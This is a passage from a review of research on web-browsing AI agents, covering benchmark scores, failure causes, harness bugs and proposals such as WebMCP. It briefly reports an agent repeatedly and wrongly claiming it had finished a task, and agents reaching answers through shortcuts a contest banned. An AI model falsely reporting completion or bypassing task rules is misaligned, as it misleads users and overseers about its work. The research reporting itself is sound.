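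| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | – | – | 12.6% | – |

GPT-5 mini passes 83.1% of the tasks with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with pixel control. The pages, checks and harness are the same in both cases, so the model can evidently use the tree to operate many controls that it can't hit from a screenshot alone. Switching from the tree to pixel control lowers Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate by only about four points and raises GPT-5.4's by two. A claim that agents can't operate some control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model and whether it used the tree or screenshots.

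Crowded pages widen the gap between pixel control and the accessibility tree. Averaged over the models, moderate clutter around the control lowers scores by 14.3 points with pixel control and 0.2 points with the tree. Tight spacing lowers them by 13.6 and 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 does better with pixel control on clean pages (86.1%, against 81.6% with the tree) but worse on moderately cluttered ones (72.6% against 82.3%). Most ComponentBench pages are clean, whereas a real booking site surrounds its calendar with offers, maps and banners, so the overall pixel scores probably overstate how well agents operate controls on real sites.

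Agents also often need more steps than people do, and they take longer. Gemini 3 Flash with Browser Use passes 95.2% of tasks, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed, even though one of its steps can contain four actions. On the tasks they solved, the fastest combination of model and method took 3.7 times as long as the person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long.

The researchers ran four of the models twice on a sample of 278 tasks to see how much the results depend on chance. No model's overall score changed by more than 1.4 points. GPT-5 mini with pixel control scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. Many of these unstable tasks involved dragging or sliders. An agent may therefore fail to operate such a control in one run and succeed in the next, even if its average score stays the same.

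### The hardest controls

The table shows the five hardest families and the three easiest, averaged over six models, without UI-TARS.

| Family | Tree and screenshot | Set-of-Marks | Pixel control | Browser Use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag-and-drop | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 29.7% | 47.7% |
| Sliders and other precise input | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Text and code editors | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 83.6% | 61.9% |
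| Dates and times | 76.2% | 65.8% | 59.4% | 83.4% | 71.2% |
| Panels that open, resize or scroll | 76.0% | 64.1% | 68.3% | 80.1% | 72.1% |
| Checkboxes, switches and similar | 85.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% | 97.2% | 86.3% |
| Pop-ups and other overlays | 91.0% | 88.6% | 80.7% | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Commands and navigation | 96.1% | 89.9% | 83.1% | 97.3% | 91.6% |

Browser Use has the highest overall scores and is by far the best method for editors, but it is the worst at drag-and-drop because it cannot perform a real drag. A developer whose agent will mostly rearrange cards on a planning board should therefore choose a different method from one whose agent will edit documents.

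The hardest single type of control for agents is a table column edge that must be dragged to resize the column, with a success rate of 24.4%. Window splitters follow at 38.3%, then sliders with two handles, such as those for a price range, at 39.9%. People needed fewer than two steps for each. Agents succeed less than 60% of the time on nine types that take people two steps or fewer on average, and no type is hard for people but easy for agents. Before running the agents, the researchers rated each task for seven sorts of difficulty. The precision required was the best predictor of failure, with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.09 for the number of similar-looking elements on the page.

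The ordinary dropdown is surprisingly among the hardest types. Agents passed 53.1% of the tasks that used the browser's built-in menu, though these tasks took people only 1.4 steps. A likely reason is that the menu's open list doesn't appear in screenshots, as Han observed.

The seven models in ComponentBench average 71.2% on date and time controls, which people use to book hotels, but only 48.9% on picking a start and end that each include a time. That control is laborious for people too, taking them 10.5 steps on average. Amazon wanted Nova Act to pass 90% on three kinds of control, but only one of these, pop-ups, averages close to 90% in ComponentBench. Nova Act is not among the seven models, although an Amazon laboratory helped build the test.

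### Why the attempts fail

Guan and colleagues sorted the failures in two ways. They used a program to assign a main cause to each of 8,864 failed attempts by five models, excluding Browser Use. Separately, they used GPT-5.4 to review the logs and screenshots of 2,752 failures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Main cause | Program, five models | GPT-5.4, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Slider or meter set to the wrong value | 20.2% | – |
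| Temporary state lost | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Confirmation missing | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Wrong target | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repetition with no clearer cause | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Control's special procedure not followed | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Drag not carried out | 4.3% | – |
| Wrong value chosen | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The shares are rough. The program first guessed the cause of each failure from the type of control, so it labelled a slider failure as a wrong value unless the record pointed to another cause. GPT-5.4 had no category for badly set sliders or failed drags, so it put them in other categories, which inflates some of those figures. Claude Opus 4.8 re-examined 20 sample cases and changed the label on five. Even so, both methods show that agents often lose temporary states, fail to confirm and act on the wrong thing.

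Agents usually grab the right slider or meter but can't stop it at the right place. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. It picked the correct row from the start and moved the bar from 15% to 28%, with smaller and smaller nudges, until it ran out of steps. The bar was about 100 pixels wide, so one percentage point corresponded to about one pixel. A person can watch the number change while dragging and let go at 42, but an agent that looks only between actions has to predict where to let go. The agent understood the instruction, so more reasoning about it would hardly have helped.

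A temporary state, such as an open menu, a text selection or a cell in editing mode, lasts only while the user maintains it. Agents could usually find the item they wanted in a right-click menu but had difficulty controlling the menu after it opened. In text editors, they found the formatting toolbar but couldn't keep the text selected while they used it. Without the selection, pressing Bold doesn't format the intended words, and the agent has to start again.

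An agent misses a confirmation when, for example, it chooses the right hotel dates but moves on without pressing Apply. Missing procedures are failures where the agent doesn't know the steps a control requires, such as putting a table cell into editing mode before typing.

Agents can choose the wrong copy of a control, as with the three tables, or miss the item they are aiming for. GPT-5 mini had to drag "Editor" from a list of available roles to a list of assigned ones, but it grabbed the row above and assigned "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" too, but never removed "Admin". The dragging worked both times. On a real site, the mistake would have given someone administrator rights.

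In 55.8% of failed attempts, the agent ends up repeating the same action. The researchers treat these loops as a symptom because they occur at similar rates, between about 48% and 67%, whatever the underlying cause of failure. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini had to put the cards on a planning board into the order shown in a reference panel. It misread the panel, decided that the cards already matched, and spent all 20 steps reporting that it had finished. A harness that detects repetition could have ended that run sooner, but the agent would still have misread the panel.

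### Typing, clicking and scrolling

Researchers have also looked for weak points by type of action instead of type of control. Li and Waldo's WebSuite was an early attempt in 2024, using a taxonomy of web actions to diagnose why agents fail. Hachalli Karanam and Kennady (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing*, later reported success rates for each type of action, from agents that tested websites for bugs:

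| Action | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a web address | 187 | 187 | 100% |
| Fill in a field | 237 | 235 | 99.2% |
| Click | 212 | 177 | 83.5% |
| Scroll | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |

The order is plausible. To fill in a field, an agent names the field and the text, and the harness does the rest. Clicks failed when the page changed between the decision and the click, when content was still loading, or when several elements looked alike. Scrolling failed partly because many pages load more content as the user moves down, so the page no longer matched the one the agent had planned for. Feeds that keep loading as the user scrolls are also among the hardest controls in ComponentBench, at 53.3%.

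The exact rates deserve little weight. With only 20 scrolls, the true success rate for scrolling could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Most of the testing took place on a shop that Hachalli Karanam and Kennady built themselves, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 2 Vision often voting together on each action. Their reference list also gives several different papers the same identification number, which is a reason to be less confident in the rest of their work. Judging by the reasons they give for failures, an action seems to have counted as a success if the browser could carry it out, even if the agent had typed the check-out date into the check-in field.

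A 99.2% rate for filling in fields therefore doesn't conflict with ComponentBench's 71.2% for dates and times, which often take several actions to set.

### Harder tasks and newer models

Because strong models already pass most of the 2,910 tasks, Guan and colleagues added a hard set of 912 tasks that concentrate on the controls agents find difficult. People needed an average of 5.2 steps for these, about twice as many as for the original tasks. With pixel control, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 85.4% on the full set to 60.9% on the hard set, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 77.1% to 37.7%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which the researchers tried only on the hard set, had the best pixel-control score there, at 65.4%. It matched the human number of steps on 34.1% of the tasks, and its successful runs took an average of 67 seconds, compared with seven seconds for a person.

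The researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty, so Opus 4.6 would not necessarily fail on a third of the controls it encounters. The test setup may also have lowered its score. The harness changed each screenshot's proportions before the model received it, and the browser showed no mouse pointer. The GPT models ran without OpenAI's own tools for computer use. The researchers acknowledge that agents might do better in the software their makers designed for them.

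Although the paper dates from August 2026, all of its models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The results from FineState-Bench and the bug-testing agents are older still. GPT-6 Astra scores nearly 16 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ScreenSpot-Pro, so it should choose the wrong element less often than the models in ComponentBench did, and should find it easier to grab a thin column edge. It is harder to predict how well the newest models keep a menu open, remember to press Apply or stop a slider at 42%, because a grounding test ends before those steps.

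## Where does searching a website go wrong?

Searching a website means using several of these controls in a row. The agent has to find the search box, word the query, submit it, set the filters and sort order, read the results, open the right one and check it against the request. Most mistakes produce no error message, so the agent can carry on and return an answer that looks correct.

### One request with three constraints

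Suppose a user wants the best-rated wireless, noise-cancelling headphones under $200. The table shows one possible mistake at each step.

| Step | Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find the search box | The agent uses the box that searches the help pages | It gets articles about returning headphones |
| Word the query | It types the whole request, including "under $200" | The shop matches the words and lists a $249 pair |
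| Submit | It types the query but never presses Enter | It picks from the headphones advertised on the homepage |
| Filter | It sets the price limit to $150 | It recommends a $139 pair and never sees a better-rated one at $189 |
| Sort | It leaves the list on "Featured" | It recommends a sponsored pair |
| Read the results | It takes the rating from the product next door | It recommends a poorly rated pair |
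| Open a result | It opens the wired version of the right model | The name and photo look correct |
| Check | It accepts "noise-isolating" as noise cancelling | The headphones lack a feature the user asked for |

The $139 pair is the most plausible wrong answer. It is wireless, has noise cancelling and costs less than $200, so checking it against the three constraints reveals no error. If the agent had set the price limit too high instead of too low, it could have noticed the mistake from the price on the product page. Checking the final choice can therefore reveal that a filter is too wide, but the agent has to check the filter itself to find out that it is too narrow.

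One mistake can also lead to another. In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Gaur and Lane (2026) imagine an agent with a similar request that finds a suitable pair of headphones for $179. A cookie banner covers the "Add to Cart" button, so the agent accepts the cookies and wrongly concludes that it has added the headphones. When it finds the cart empty, it starts a new search and reaches the checkout with a wired pair for $350. Gaur and Lane blame the long page descriptions that agents reread at every step, which bury the original request. They made up the example to argue for a different design, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

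There is some evidence that agents can finish a search and still give poor answers. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* reports on agents that had to collect several pieces of information from the web. Training raised the share of runs in which the agent finished from 50.7% to 96.0%, but answer scores rose only from 0.25 to 0.45, on a scale up to 1 that penalises both missing and unsupported items.

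### Filters, sorting and numbers

In early 2025, filters were the main weakness of the best web agent. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) reviewed by hand what six agents did on the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark they introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*. OpenAI's Operator completed the most tasks, 61.3%, while four of the others completed only about 30% each. Wrong or missing filters and sort orders made up 57.7% of Operator's errors, and straying from the right route through the site made up 19.6%. If those shares hold for all its failures, Operator failed about 22% of the tasks because of filtering and sorting errors.

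Operator often overlooked limits on numbers and dates or entered the wrong range. It still used filters better than the other agents, and it often rechecked the request and corrected its filters. The others relied too much on broad keyword searches and ignored some requirements. Filter errors may have made up a large share of Operator's errors partly because it avoided cruder mistakes.

The grading was also strict. Xue and colleagues built an automatic judge called WebJudge, which fails an agent that types all the requirements into the search box, because the results may not all meet them. It also fails an agent that sets a price filter of $0 to $200 when the user asked for $25 to $200, a difference that wouldn't matter to a shopper who found a suitable item for $120. If the human reviewers applied the same standard, some of Operator's errors were harmless.

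According to *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research tasks, human experts usually narrow a search with structured filters, whereas agents often guess an answer and then look for confirmation. Guessing can work when the agent only needs a product that meets the constraints. It works badly when the agent needs the best-rated product, because confirming that one product has a high rating doesn't rule out a higher-rated one.

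Agents have since improved a lot on this test. By July 2026, the best score listed by Steel.dev, a vendor that keeps leaderboards of browser agents, was 97.0%.

### Reaching the page and getting the answer

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, separate finding the right page from reading the answer off it. Their test has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites in several languages. Each task starts on a given site, and the agent may not use a search engine. The tasks fall into three protocols:

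- **Protocol I** has 1,000 navigation tasks, in which the agent only has to reach the right page or list of results. In one, it must search AOL for "the best gifts for women" and find videos from the past week that last 5 to 20 minutes.
- **Protocol II** also has 1,000 navigation tasks, 550 of them shared with Protocol I, but the agent receives written directions for the site.
- **Protocol III** has 100 full retrieval tasks, in which the agent must return the correct answer. One asks for the required prerequisites of an algorithms course in MIT's 2021–22 catalogue.

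Dong and colleagues built NavEval to judge navigation automatically. A language model receives the task, the agent's actions, the addresses it visited, the final screenshot and a cleaned-up log of the requests that the browser sent to the site. The log is included because a screenshot may not show which filters are active. When an agent limits videos to 5 to 20 minutes, for example, the browser may send those two numbers to the site, and NavEval can check them in the log. The model splits the task into requirements, and the agent must meet all of them, with exact matches for ranges. NavEval's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 91.2% of attempts, compared with 81.0% for WebJudge running on the same model.

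The next table gives success rates according to the human reviewers. SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Agent | Navigation | Navigation with directions | Full retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 45.2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.1% | 36.3% | 16% |
| Browser Use | 24.0% | 31.6% | 11% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 16.5% | 24.8% | 8% |
| Agent-E | 11.6% | 20.4% | 9% |
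| SeeAct | 9.2% | 17.1% | 6% |

The columns cover different tasks, so Dong and colleagues also made two direct comparisons. First, they gave the two best agents directions for the Protocol I tasks. Gemini's success rate, as scored by NavEval, rose from 40.9% to 49.2%, and Claude's rose from 31.3% to 39.7%. Both agents still failed more than half the tasks, so not knowing how to navigate a site explains only a small part of their failures.

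The second comparison used the full retrieval tasks. Gemini reached the right page in 43% of them and gave the right answer in 21%. For Claude, the figures were 34% and 16%. Both agents therefore answered correctly about half the time they reached the right page. Dong and colleagues conclude that navigation alone is an "insufficient predictor" of success. It does help predict success, since the three best navigators were also the three best at full retrieval, in the same order.

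The researchers made the answers hard to extract. They preferred less popular sources, documents that exist in several versions, and questions whose answer is a complete list, where one missing item means failure. An agent looking for the MIT prerequisites could easily read them from the wrong year's catalogue. On an ordinary shopping site, agents might lose fewer points after reaching the right page. But the agents also made simpler mistakes. In one navigation task, Gemini had to look up Stephen Curry's score in the latest game, and it tried to click through to more detail when the score was already on the screen.

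Newer models do better. Han copied the full retrieval leaderboard in September 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 led with 47% and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 28%. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5 was on the leaderboard. Han's agent, WebFovea, scored 57 out of 100 in a related contest, but on different tasks. Of the 100 public tasks, 13 had reference answers that were outdated, a problem Han noticed, or that used a different definition.

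### Searching the web instead of the site

In many AI systems, the model searches by sending a query to a search engine through a tool and getting back text, without operating a website. In the simplest such system in *Web$hell* (2026), software fetches the pages that the search finds and passes their text to the model. The model still has to word the query well and judge what it reads, but it doesn't have to find a search box or set a price slider.

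Agents can look better at using websites than they are when they find answers through a search engine or another shortcut. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of tasks from WebVoyager, an older test on 15 live websites. On Online-Mind2Web, it solved 22%, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. Han found the same problem in an early version of WebFovea, which got 58% of its correct answers through shortcuts such as using search engines or requesting a site's data directly.

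A high score on web research is poor evidence that a model can search within a particular site. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists Kimi K3 at 91.2% on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 research questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. That is only a point behind the leader, but the same model scores 28% on WebRetriever's full retrieval tasks. The two benchmarks also use different questions and software, so the difficulty of operating websites may explain only part of the gap.

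Agents also fall back on search engines when a site is hard to use. In *AX is the New AEO* (2026), agents gathered information about 1,056 businesses. They made an average of 1.8 web searches per run for businesses whose sites were easiest for agents to read and 4.5 for those whose sites were hardest. Web search supplied 25% of the answer when a site was not ready for agents, about twice the share for other sites. Search results may be good enough for a company's history, but prices on other websites may be out of date.

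### What comes after the search

Users often want an agent to do something with the information it finds. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested agents on KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks that require researching a topic on the live web and turning the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office programs. One task asks for a presentation on the history of video games for 12-year-olds, with five sections, a reliable source for each, and images and citations in specified places. The researchers estimated that a task takes a person more than two hours on average.

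The best agent was Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, running Claude Opus 4.7. To complete a task, it had to pass all of the task's checks, about 25 on average. It passed about 65% of the checks in each task on average, but completed only three of the 110 tasks (2.7%), all of them document tasks. If the checks were independent, the agent would have to pass about 97% of them to complete half the tasks.

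Grading errors could make the rate of complete success look lower than it is. The grading programs, some of which rely on language models, matched a human expert's judgment on 82 of 100 sampled checks, and a single wrongly failed check fails the whole task. But many of the results were unusable. One slide deck was a visual mess even though it passed 59% of its checks.

The evidence is mixed on whether the hard part comes after the search. Comet passed 83.2% of the checks that compared exact values or text, but only 65.2% of those on layout. It did worst on checks of the file's structure, at 60.8%, although 84 of the 124 failures there came from a single task. It passed about two thirds of the checks on whether it had retrieved the right information, which is no better than its overall average. But those checks are run on the finished file, so an agent also fails them when it finds the right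 figure and never enters it.

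## Does the fault lie with the model or with the software that carries out its actions?

When an agent clicks on an empty part of a page, the model may have chosen the wrong spot, or the harness (the software that carries out the model's actions) may have clicked somewhere other than the spot the model chose. Both mistakes look the same in a screenshot, so a developer can easily blame the model for a bug in the harness.

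Han found many such bugs while building WebFovea, which came second in a 2026 contest based on WebRetriever's full retrieval tasks. The contest allowed only certain models, and Han used Claude Opus 4.6 for every submission. The organisers gave each team a template harness that they had written for a different model, UI-TARS.

### The four stages of an action

Han divides each step into four stages. In parsing, the harness turns the model's written reply into an action. In execution, it carries out that action on the page. In feedback, it returns the result of the action to the model, and in observation it shows the model the next view. A step can fail at any of these stages even when the model has made the right decision.

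**Parsing.** The model sometimes ended its reply with a special marker, the kind that separates turns in a conversation, and the harness typed the marker into the website. In one task, the agent had to find the consumer price index for June 2022 on a statistics site, but the site included the marker in the search and found nothing. The model identified the problem but kept producing the marker until it ran out of steps. The harness copied every reply into the history, so the model's mistake stayed in its input, much as in Sinha and colleagues' addition task.

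These markers appeared in 15 of 305 attempts. Han could score 13 of those, and only one succeeded, compared with 41.7% of the clean attempts. This difference may exaggerate the harm the markers cause, because an attempt that is already going badly lasts longer and gives the model more chances to produce one. The fault lies with both the model, which wrote the markers, probably imitating similar ones in the template's prompt, and the harness, which could have removed them. When Han applied a filter to 7,705 recorded steps, it corrected all 551 that contained stray markers and left the others unchanged.

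The template's prompt told the model to end its text with a line break when it wanted to submit a search. The model ended 79 of its 356 typing actions that way, but the harness never pressed Enter in response. To an observer, the agent would have appeared to forget to submit its query.

Many sites embed charts or documents from other sites in a frame, which is a page within the page. Han's harness checked for changes only in the outer page, so when a click inside a frame succeeded, it reported to the model that nothing had happened, and the model abandoned the action.

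The template could hover over a chart to reveal its hidden values, but its prompt didn't mention this action, so the model didn't use it. Han tested the agent on five tasks that depended on such values. It solved none at first. Once it could hover, it solved four, though Han had also corrected its clicks by then.

In one task that involved three of the stages, the agent had to find Bolivia's 2024 score for "group grievance" on an embedded dashboard. Its first click on "Bolivia" had no effect. After the second click, the harness detected that the frame had not changed and triggered the click through the page's code instead. The dashboard switched to Bolivia, and the agent moved the pointer over the chart and read the answer, 6.7. Earlier versions had never solved this task, even with 80 steps.

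### Clicks at three quarters of the right position

The most damaging bug was a mistake in converting coordinates. The harness took screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels and treated the model's coordinates as positions in an image of that size. But the service that ran the model first shrank each screenshot to about 1440 by 810, three quarters of the original width and height. Every click therefore landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges.

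On the film site IMDb, for example, the model aimed at a "Movie" option at about (284, 396) in the shrunken picture. On the real page, the option was a third further in each direction, at about (379, 528). The old harness used the model's coordinates almost unchanged, so its click missed by about 160 pixels.

The click is always off by a quarter of the target's distance from the top-left corner. For a button 40 pixels from the left edge and 40 from the top, the error is 14 pixels, so the click may still hit it. In the middle of the page, the error is 275 pixels. An agent with this bug might therefore be able to use a menu in the top-left corner but fail at nearly everything else, which could look like a weakness with certain kinds of control.

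Han noticed that none of the 1,312 clicks in the first full run had landed beyond 1440 pixels across or 810 down. A test picture with six markers at known positions confirmed that the model was aiming accurately, but at a shrunken screenshot, and the harness was not scaling its coordinates back up. The corrected harness shrinks the screenshot itself and uses the resulting size to scale the coordinates. On one real page, clicks missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels with the old harness and landed within 5 pixels of each with the new one.

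Han then compared the old and new versions on 24 tasks. The old version solved eight, and the new one solved those eight and 12 more. The share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. If the changes had made no difference, all 12 tasks whose results changed would have moved in the same direction only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The new version contained other changes too, but Han credits most of the gain to the change in coordinates, because misplaced clicks had kept the agent stuck in loops. The old version could also go directly to any web address, which raised its score, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

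Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CI4A*, tested MidScene, an agent that works from screenshots. In one run, a small difference in display settings shifted its click coordinates, so it missed every date it tried to click. They discarded that run because of the error. If they had kept it, the agent would have appeared unable to use date pickers. Some of the low scores in other studies for agents that click by pixel coordinates may include similar errors that nobody noticed.

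### From 31 to 57 with the same model

Han submitted four versions of WebFovea to the contest within five days. The organisers ran each one on 100 hidden tasks.

| Date | Score | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 31.0 | Coordinate fix, actions for dropdowns and for hovering, ban on shortcuts |
| 31 August | 41.0 | Searching for text on a page, going back, better sharing-out of tasks |
| 1 September | 46.0 | Removal of stray markers, more dependable typing, Enter key |
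| 2 September | 57.0 | Clicks inside embedded frames, 80 steps per task, retries of failed calls to the model |

The coordinate fix was already in the first submission, so it did not contribute to the rise from 31 to 57. Han never submitted the original template, which solved none of ten tasks when Han ran it locally with the same model.

About seven of the first ten points came from finishing more tasks. The first submission had completed only 79 of its 100 tasks when time ran out, and the second completed 97. This was still an improvement to the harness, but it had nothing to do with clicking. Each later version contained several changes, so the official scores don't isolate the effect of any single change.

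On 100 tasks, a score near 50 has a standard error of about five points, and live websites add variation, so the rise from 41 to 46 could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the full 26-point difference. The organisers, not Han, produced these scores and deducted no points after manual review. The tests of single components are weaker evidence because one person designed the agent, chose the tasks and ran the comparisons, often on ten tasks or fewer.

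A published score therefore measures a model and a harness together. The model still matters a great deal, since pixel-control scores varied widely between models using the same harness in ComponentBench. Han also had unusually many bugs to fix because he paired Claude with a harness made for another model. A company that develops its model and harness together, as Amazon says it does, should have fewer bugs.

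Changing the harness did not fix some failures. Han took ten tasks in which the agent kept repeating a useless action and had the harness tell the model that nothing had changed. The model's reasoning mentioned the message, but the model repeated the action anyway. It solved none of the ten tasks and used as many steps as before. Han also gave the model a tool for checking a figure against the text in the page's code. The model used it in five of six test tasks but corrected no answers, partly because it searched for labels that were too vague, including one that matched 124 elements.

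Han sorted the 100 public tasks by the best result any version achieved. The agent answered about 55 correctly at least once. Most of the others failed because Han's network couldn't reach the site or the reference answer no longer applied. Six had obstacles meant to keep bots out, such as picture puzzles. About four failed because the agent couldn't operate a chart, frame or other control, and three because it made a wrong decision or never found the way to the answer. A single run would contain more of these last two kinds of failure, because counting only the best result hides tasks that the agent solved once and failed several times.

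Coordinate errors, at least, are avoidable. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes harnesses such as Microsoft's Playwright MCP, in which the model works from the accessibility tree and gives no coordinates. But the agent still has to work through the hotel calendar one click at a time, and some researchers think it shouldn't have to.

### Calling a function instead of clicking

A typed action is a function that performs a whole operation on a website. It takes named inputs, each of a set type, and returns its result in a set format. For example, a flight search might take two airports and a date, and return a list of flights with their prices as numbers. The agent supplies the inputs and never sees the website's search form.

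Jiang and colleagues call such functions "web verbs". One example takes a starting point and a destination and returns the driving time, distance and route from Google Maps. Ordinary code inside the function opens the site, types both places, presses the driving button and reads the result from the page. If a site offers a suitable API, the function can call that instead, and the agent still uses the function in the same way.

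A function may still click through the website, but a programmer works out the clicks in advance so that each agent doesn't have to. The programmer can test the code, add retries and handle common pop-ups. If something unexpected happens, the function returns an error, and the agent can try another function or operate the page itself. A log of function calls is also easier to check than a log of clicks. For example, before a payment, a program can compare the dates in the call with those the user gave.

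Jiang and colleagues wrote functions for more than ten websites and tried over 100 complex tasks, all of which succeeded. They describe two of these tasks in detail, alongside attempts by an agent that used Browser Use. In one, a user wanted to visit six museums in Anchorage and asked for hotels ranked by total distance from all six. With the directions function, the model wrote a short program that looked up the distance from each hotel to each museum and added up the distances for each hotel. The browser agent instead used the length of a single route through the museums, which is a different quantity.

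The other task was to furnish a home on a $1,000 budget by choosing one item from each of seven categories, with the highest possible total rating. Three candidates per category make 2,187 combinations, and the model wrote a program to compare them. The browser agent bought items one after another until it exceeded the budget, leaving some categories empty.

Neither failure came from a bad click. An agent that collected the prices by clicking and then wrote a program to choose among them could also have furnished the home correctly. The examples are better evidence for letting agents calculate with code than for replacing clicks. Functions would still help, because they return the prices as numbers a program can use. The perfect record on 100 tasks shows what agents can do once somebody has written the functions they need, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the browser agent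 succeeded on the same tasks.

### Functions for single controls

A site's developers could also leave its pages as they are and make each control easier for agents to operate. Qiu and colleagues tried this with Ant Design, a library of ready-made page parts that many business websites use. In their modified version, 23 kinds of control give an agent their current state, the functions they offer and the values they accept. To set a date picker to the last day of 2025, the agent calls the control's "setValue" function with "2025-12-31". If the value is invalid or the control is disabled, the agent gets an error message, so it doesn't have to judge from a screenshot whether the action worked.

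This approach suits the controls that agents find hardest. With a function like "setValue", the agent that kept nudging a load meter in ComponentBench could have entered the number directly. Qiu and colleagues report a similar improvement for cascading menus, where the user picks a province, then a city, then a district. Ordinary agents had to open each level to see the next. They took 4.2 steps on average and got 74% of these menus right. Eous, the researchers' own agent, received all the levels at once and got every menu right in an average of 1.1 steps.

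For a wider test, Qiu and colleagues rebuilt the websites in WebArena with Ant Design and ran 182 tasks. Eous could use the controls' functions, and it clicked and typed when no function applied. Every agent in the table ran on GPT-5 except MidScene, which used Seed-1.8, a model from ByteDance.

| Agent | What it received | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eous | Screenshot and control functions | 86.3% | 4.7 |
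| Eous | Accessibility tree and control functions | 75.3% | 4.2 |
| AgentOccam | Accessibility tree and screenshot | 70.3% | 10.4 |
| AgentOccam | Accessibility tree | 69.2% | 9.4 |
| MidScene | Screenshot | 61.5% | 13.0 |

Eous needed fewer than half as many steps as the other agents, and its advantage was largest on long tasks. On tasks that normally take more than ten steps, the other agents averaged 37%, while Eous with screenshots reached 74%. Small errors add up over many steps, so replacing several doubtful actions with one reliable action should help most on long tasks.

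The success rates are less clear evidence that the functions themselves helped. Eous also plans and reviews its work differently from AgentOccam, and Qiu and colleagues did not report a run of Eous with the functions switched off. The two agents that used only the accessibility tree differed by 11 tasks out of 182, which could be chance. Rebuilding the sites also made the accessibility tree about a third deeper, which may have made the pages harder for agents that had to read it without help.

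Whoever maintains the library has to adapt its controls. A site that already uses Ant Design could switch to the modified version without rewriting its own code or deciding which operations agents need. But Qiu and colleagues had to adapt the library by hand, which they describe as labour-intensive. They suggest that language models could adapt other libraries, or that an agent could add the functions to a page when it visits, but they have built neither.

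### Websites that offer functions to browsers

The proposal closest to wide use is WebMCP, which Google and Microsoft are developing. It lets a web page give the browser a list of functions that an agent may call. These functions look much like those in the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, which WebMCP is named after.

When a page opens, its code registers each function with a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. The agent chooses a function and supplies the inputs, and the browser runs the page's own code. In the demonstration in Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a user asks for an appointment on Tuesday at 2 pm. The agent calls a function named "bookSlot" with the date, time, name and email address, whereas without WebMCP it would have to find the right slot among more than 40 page elements. Because the function runs on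 the page the user has open, the agent can use the user's existing login and shopping basket, which a separate API often can't.

Developers can register functions in code or add labels to an ordinary form, as Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP is available for early preview* (2026) explains. A public trial in Chrome began in June. In August, Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* announced functions on every shop that uses Shopify's standard template system. Agents can use them to search the catalogue, look up a product, change the basket and go to the checkout. Shop owners don't have to install anything. ChatGPT's desktop app can also call such functions. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app automatically picks a function that matches the request, and may still be able to help through ordinary browsing when none is available.

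In the headphones example, a catalogue function would prevent the agent from using the wrong search box or forgetting to press Enter. The agent could still ask for headphones under $150 instead of $200, since both are valid prices, or accept the wired version of the right model.

With WebMCP, the agent still chooses a function by its description, which may not match what the function does. Apple's Safari team made this part of its case when it formally opposed WebMCP in June. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the team's statement, which in turn quotes WebMCP's specification: there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". A function called "add to basket" could also sign the user up for a subscription. A button on a page can mislead in the same way, but the user has some chance of seeing it.

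The Safari team would prefer to improve the page itself. If an agent can't tell what a control does, a blind person with a screen reader may have the same problem, and better labels would help both. Grigsby (2026) agrees in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* and thinks this principle should guide any change made to the web for agents.

The same disagreement appears in a review by the Technical Architecture Group (TAG) of the W3C, the main standards body for the web. In an interim comment in October, recorded in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the group recognised that operating pages can be slow and brittle for agents and that WebMCP addresses this. It also worried that some functions might be available only to agents and that sites might eventually stop working for people in the usual way. Some members fear that developers will lose a reason to make their pages accessible.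 They want a complete version of WebMCP based on ordinary forms before browsers ship the one based on code.

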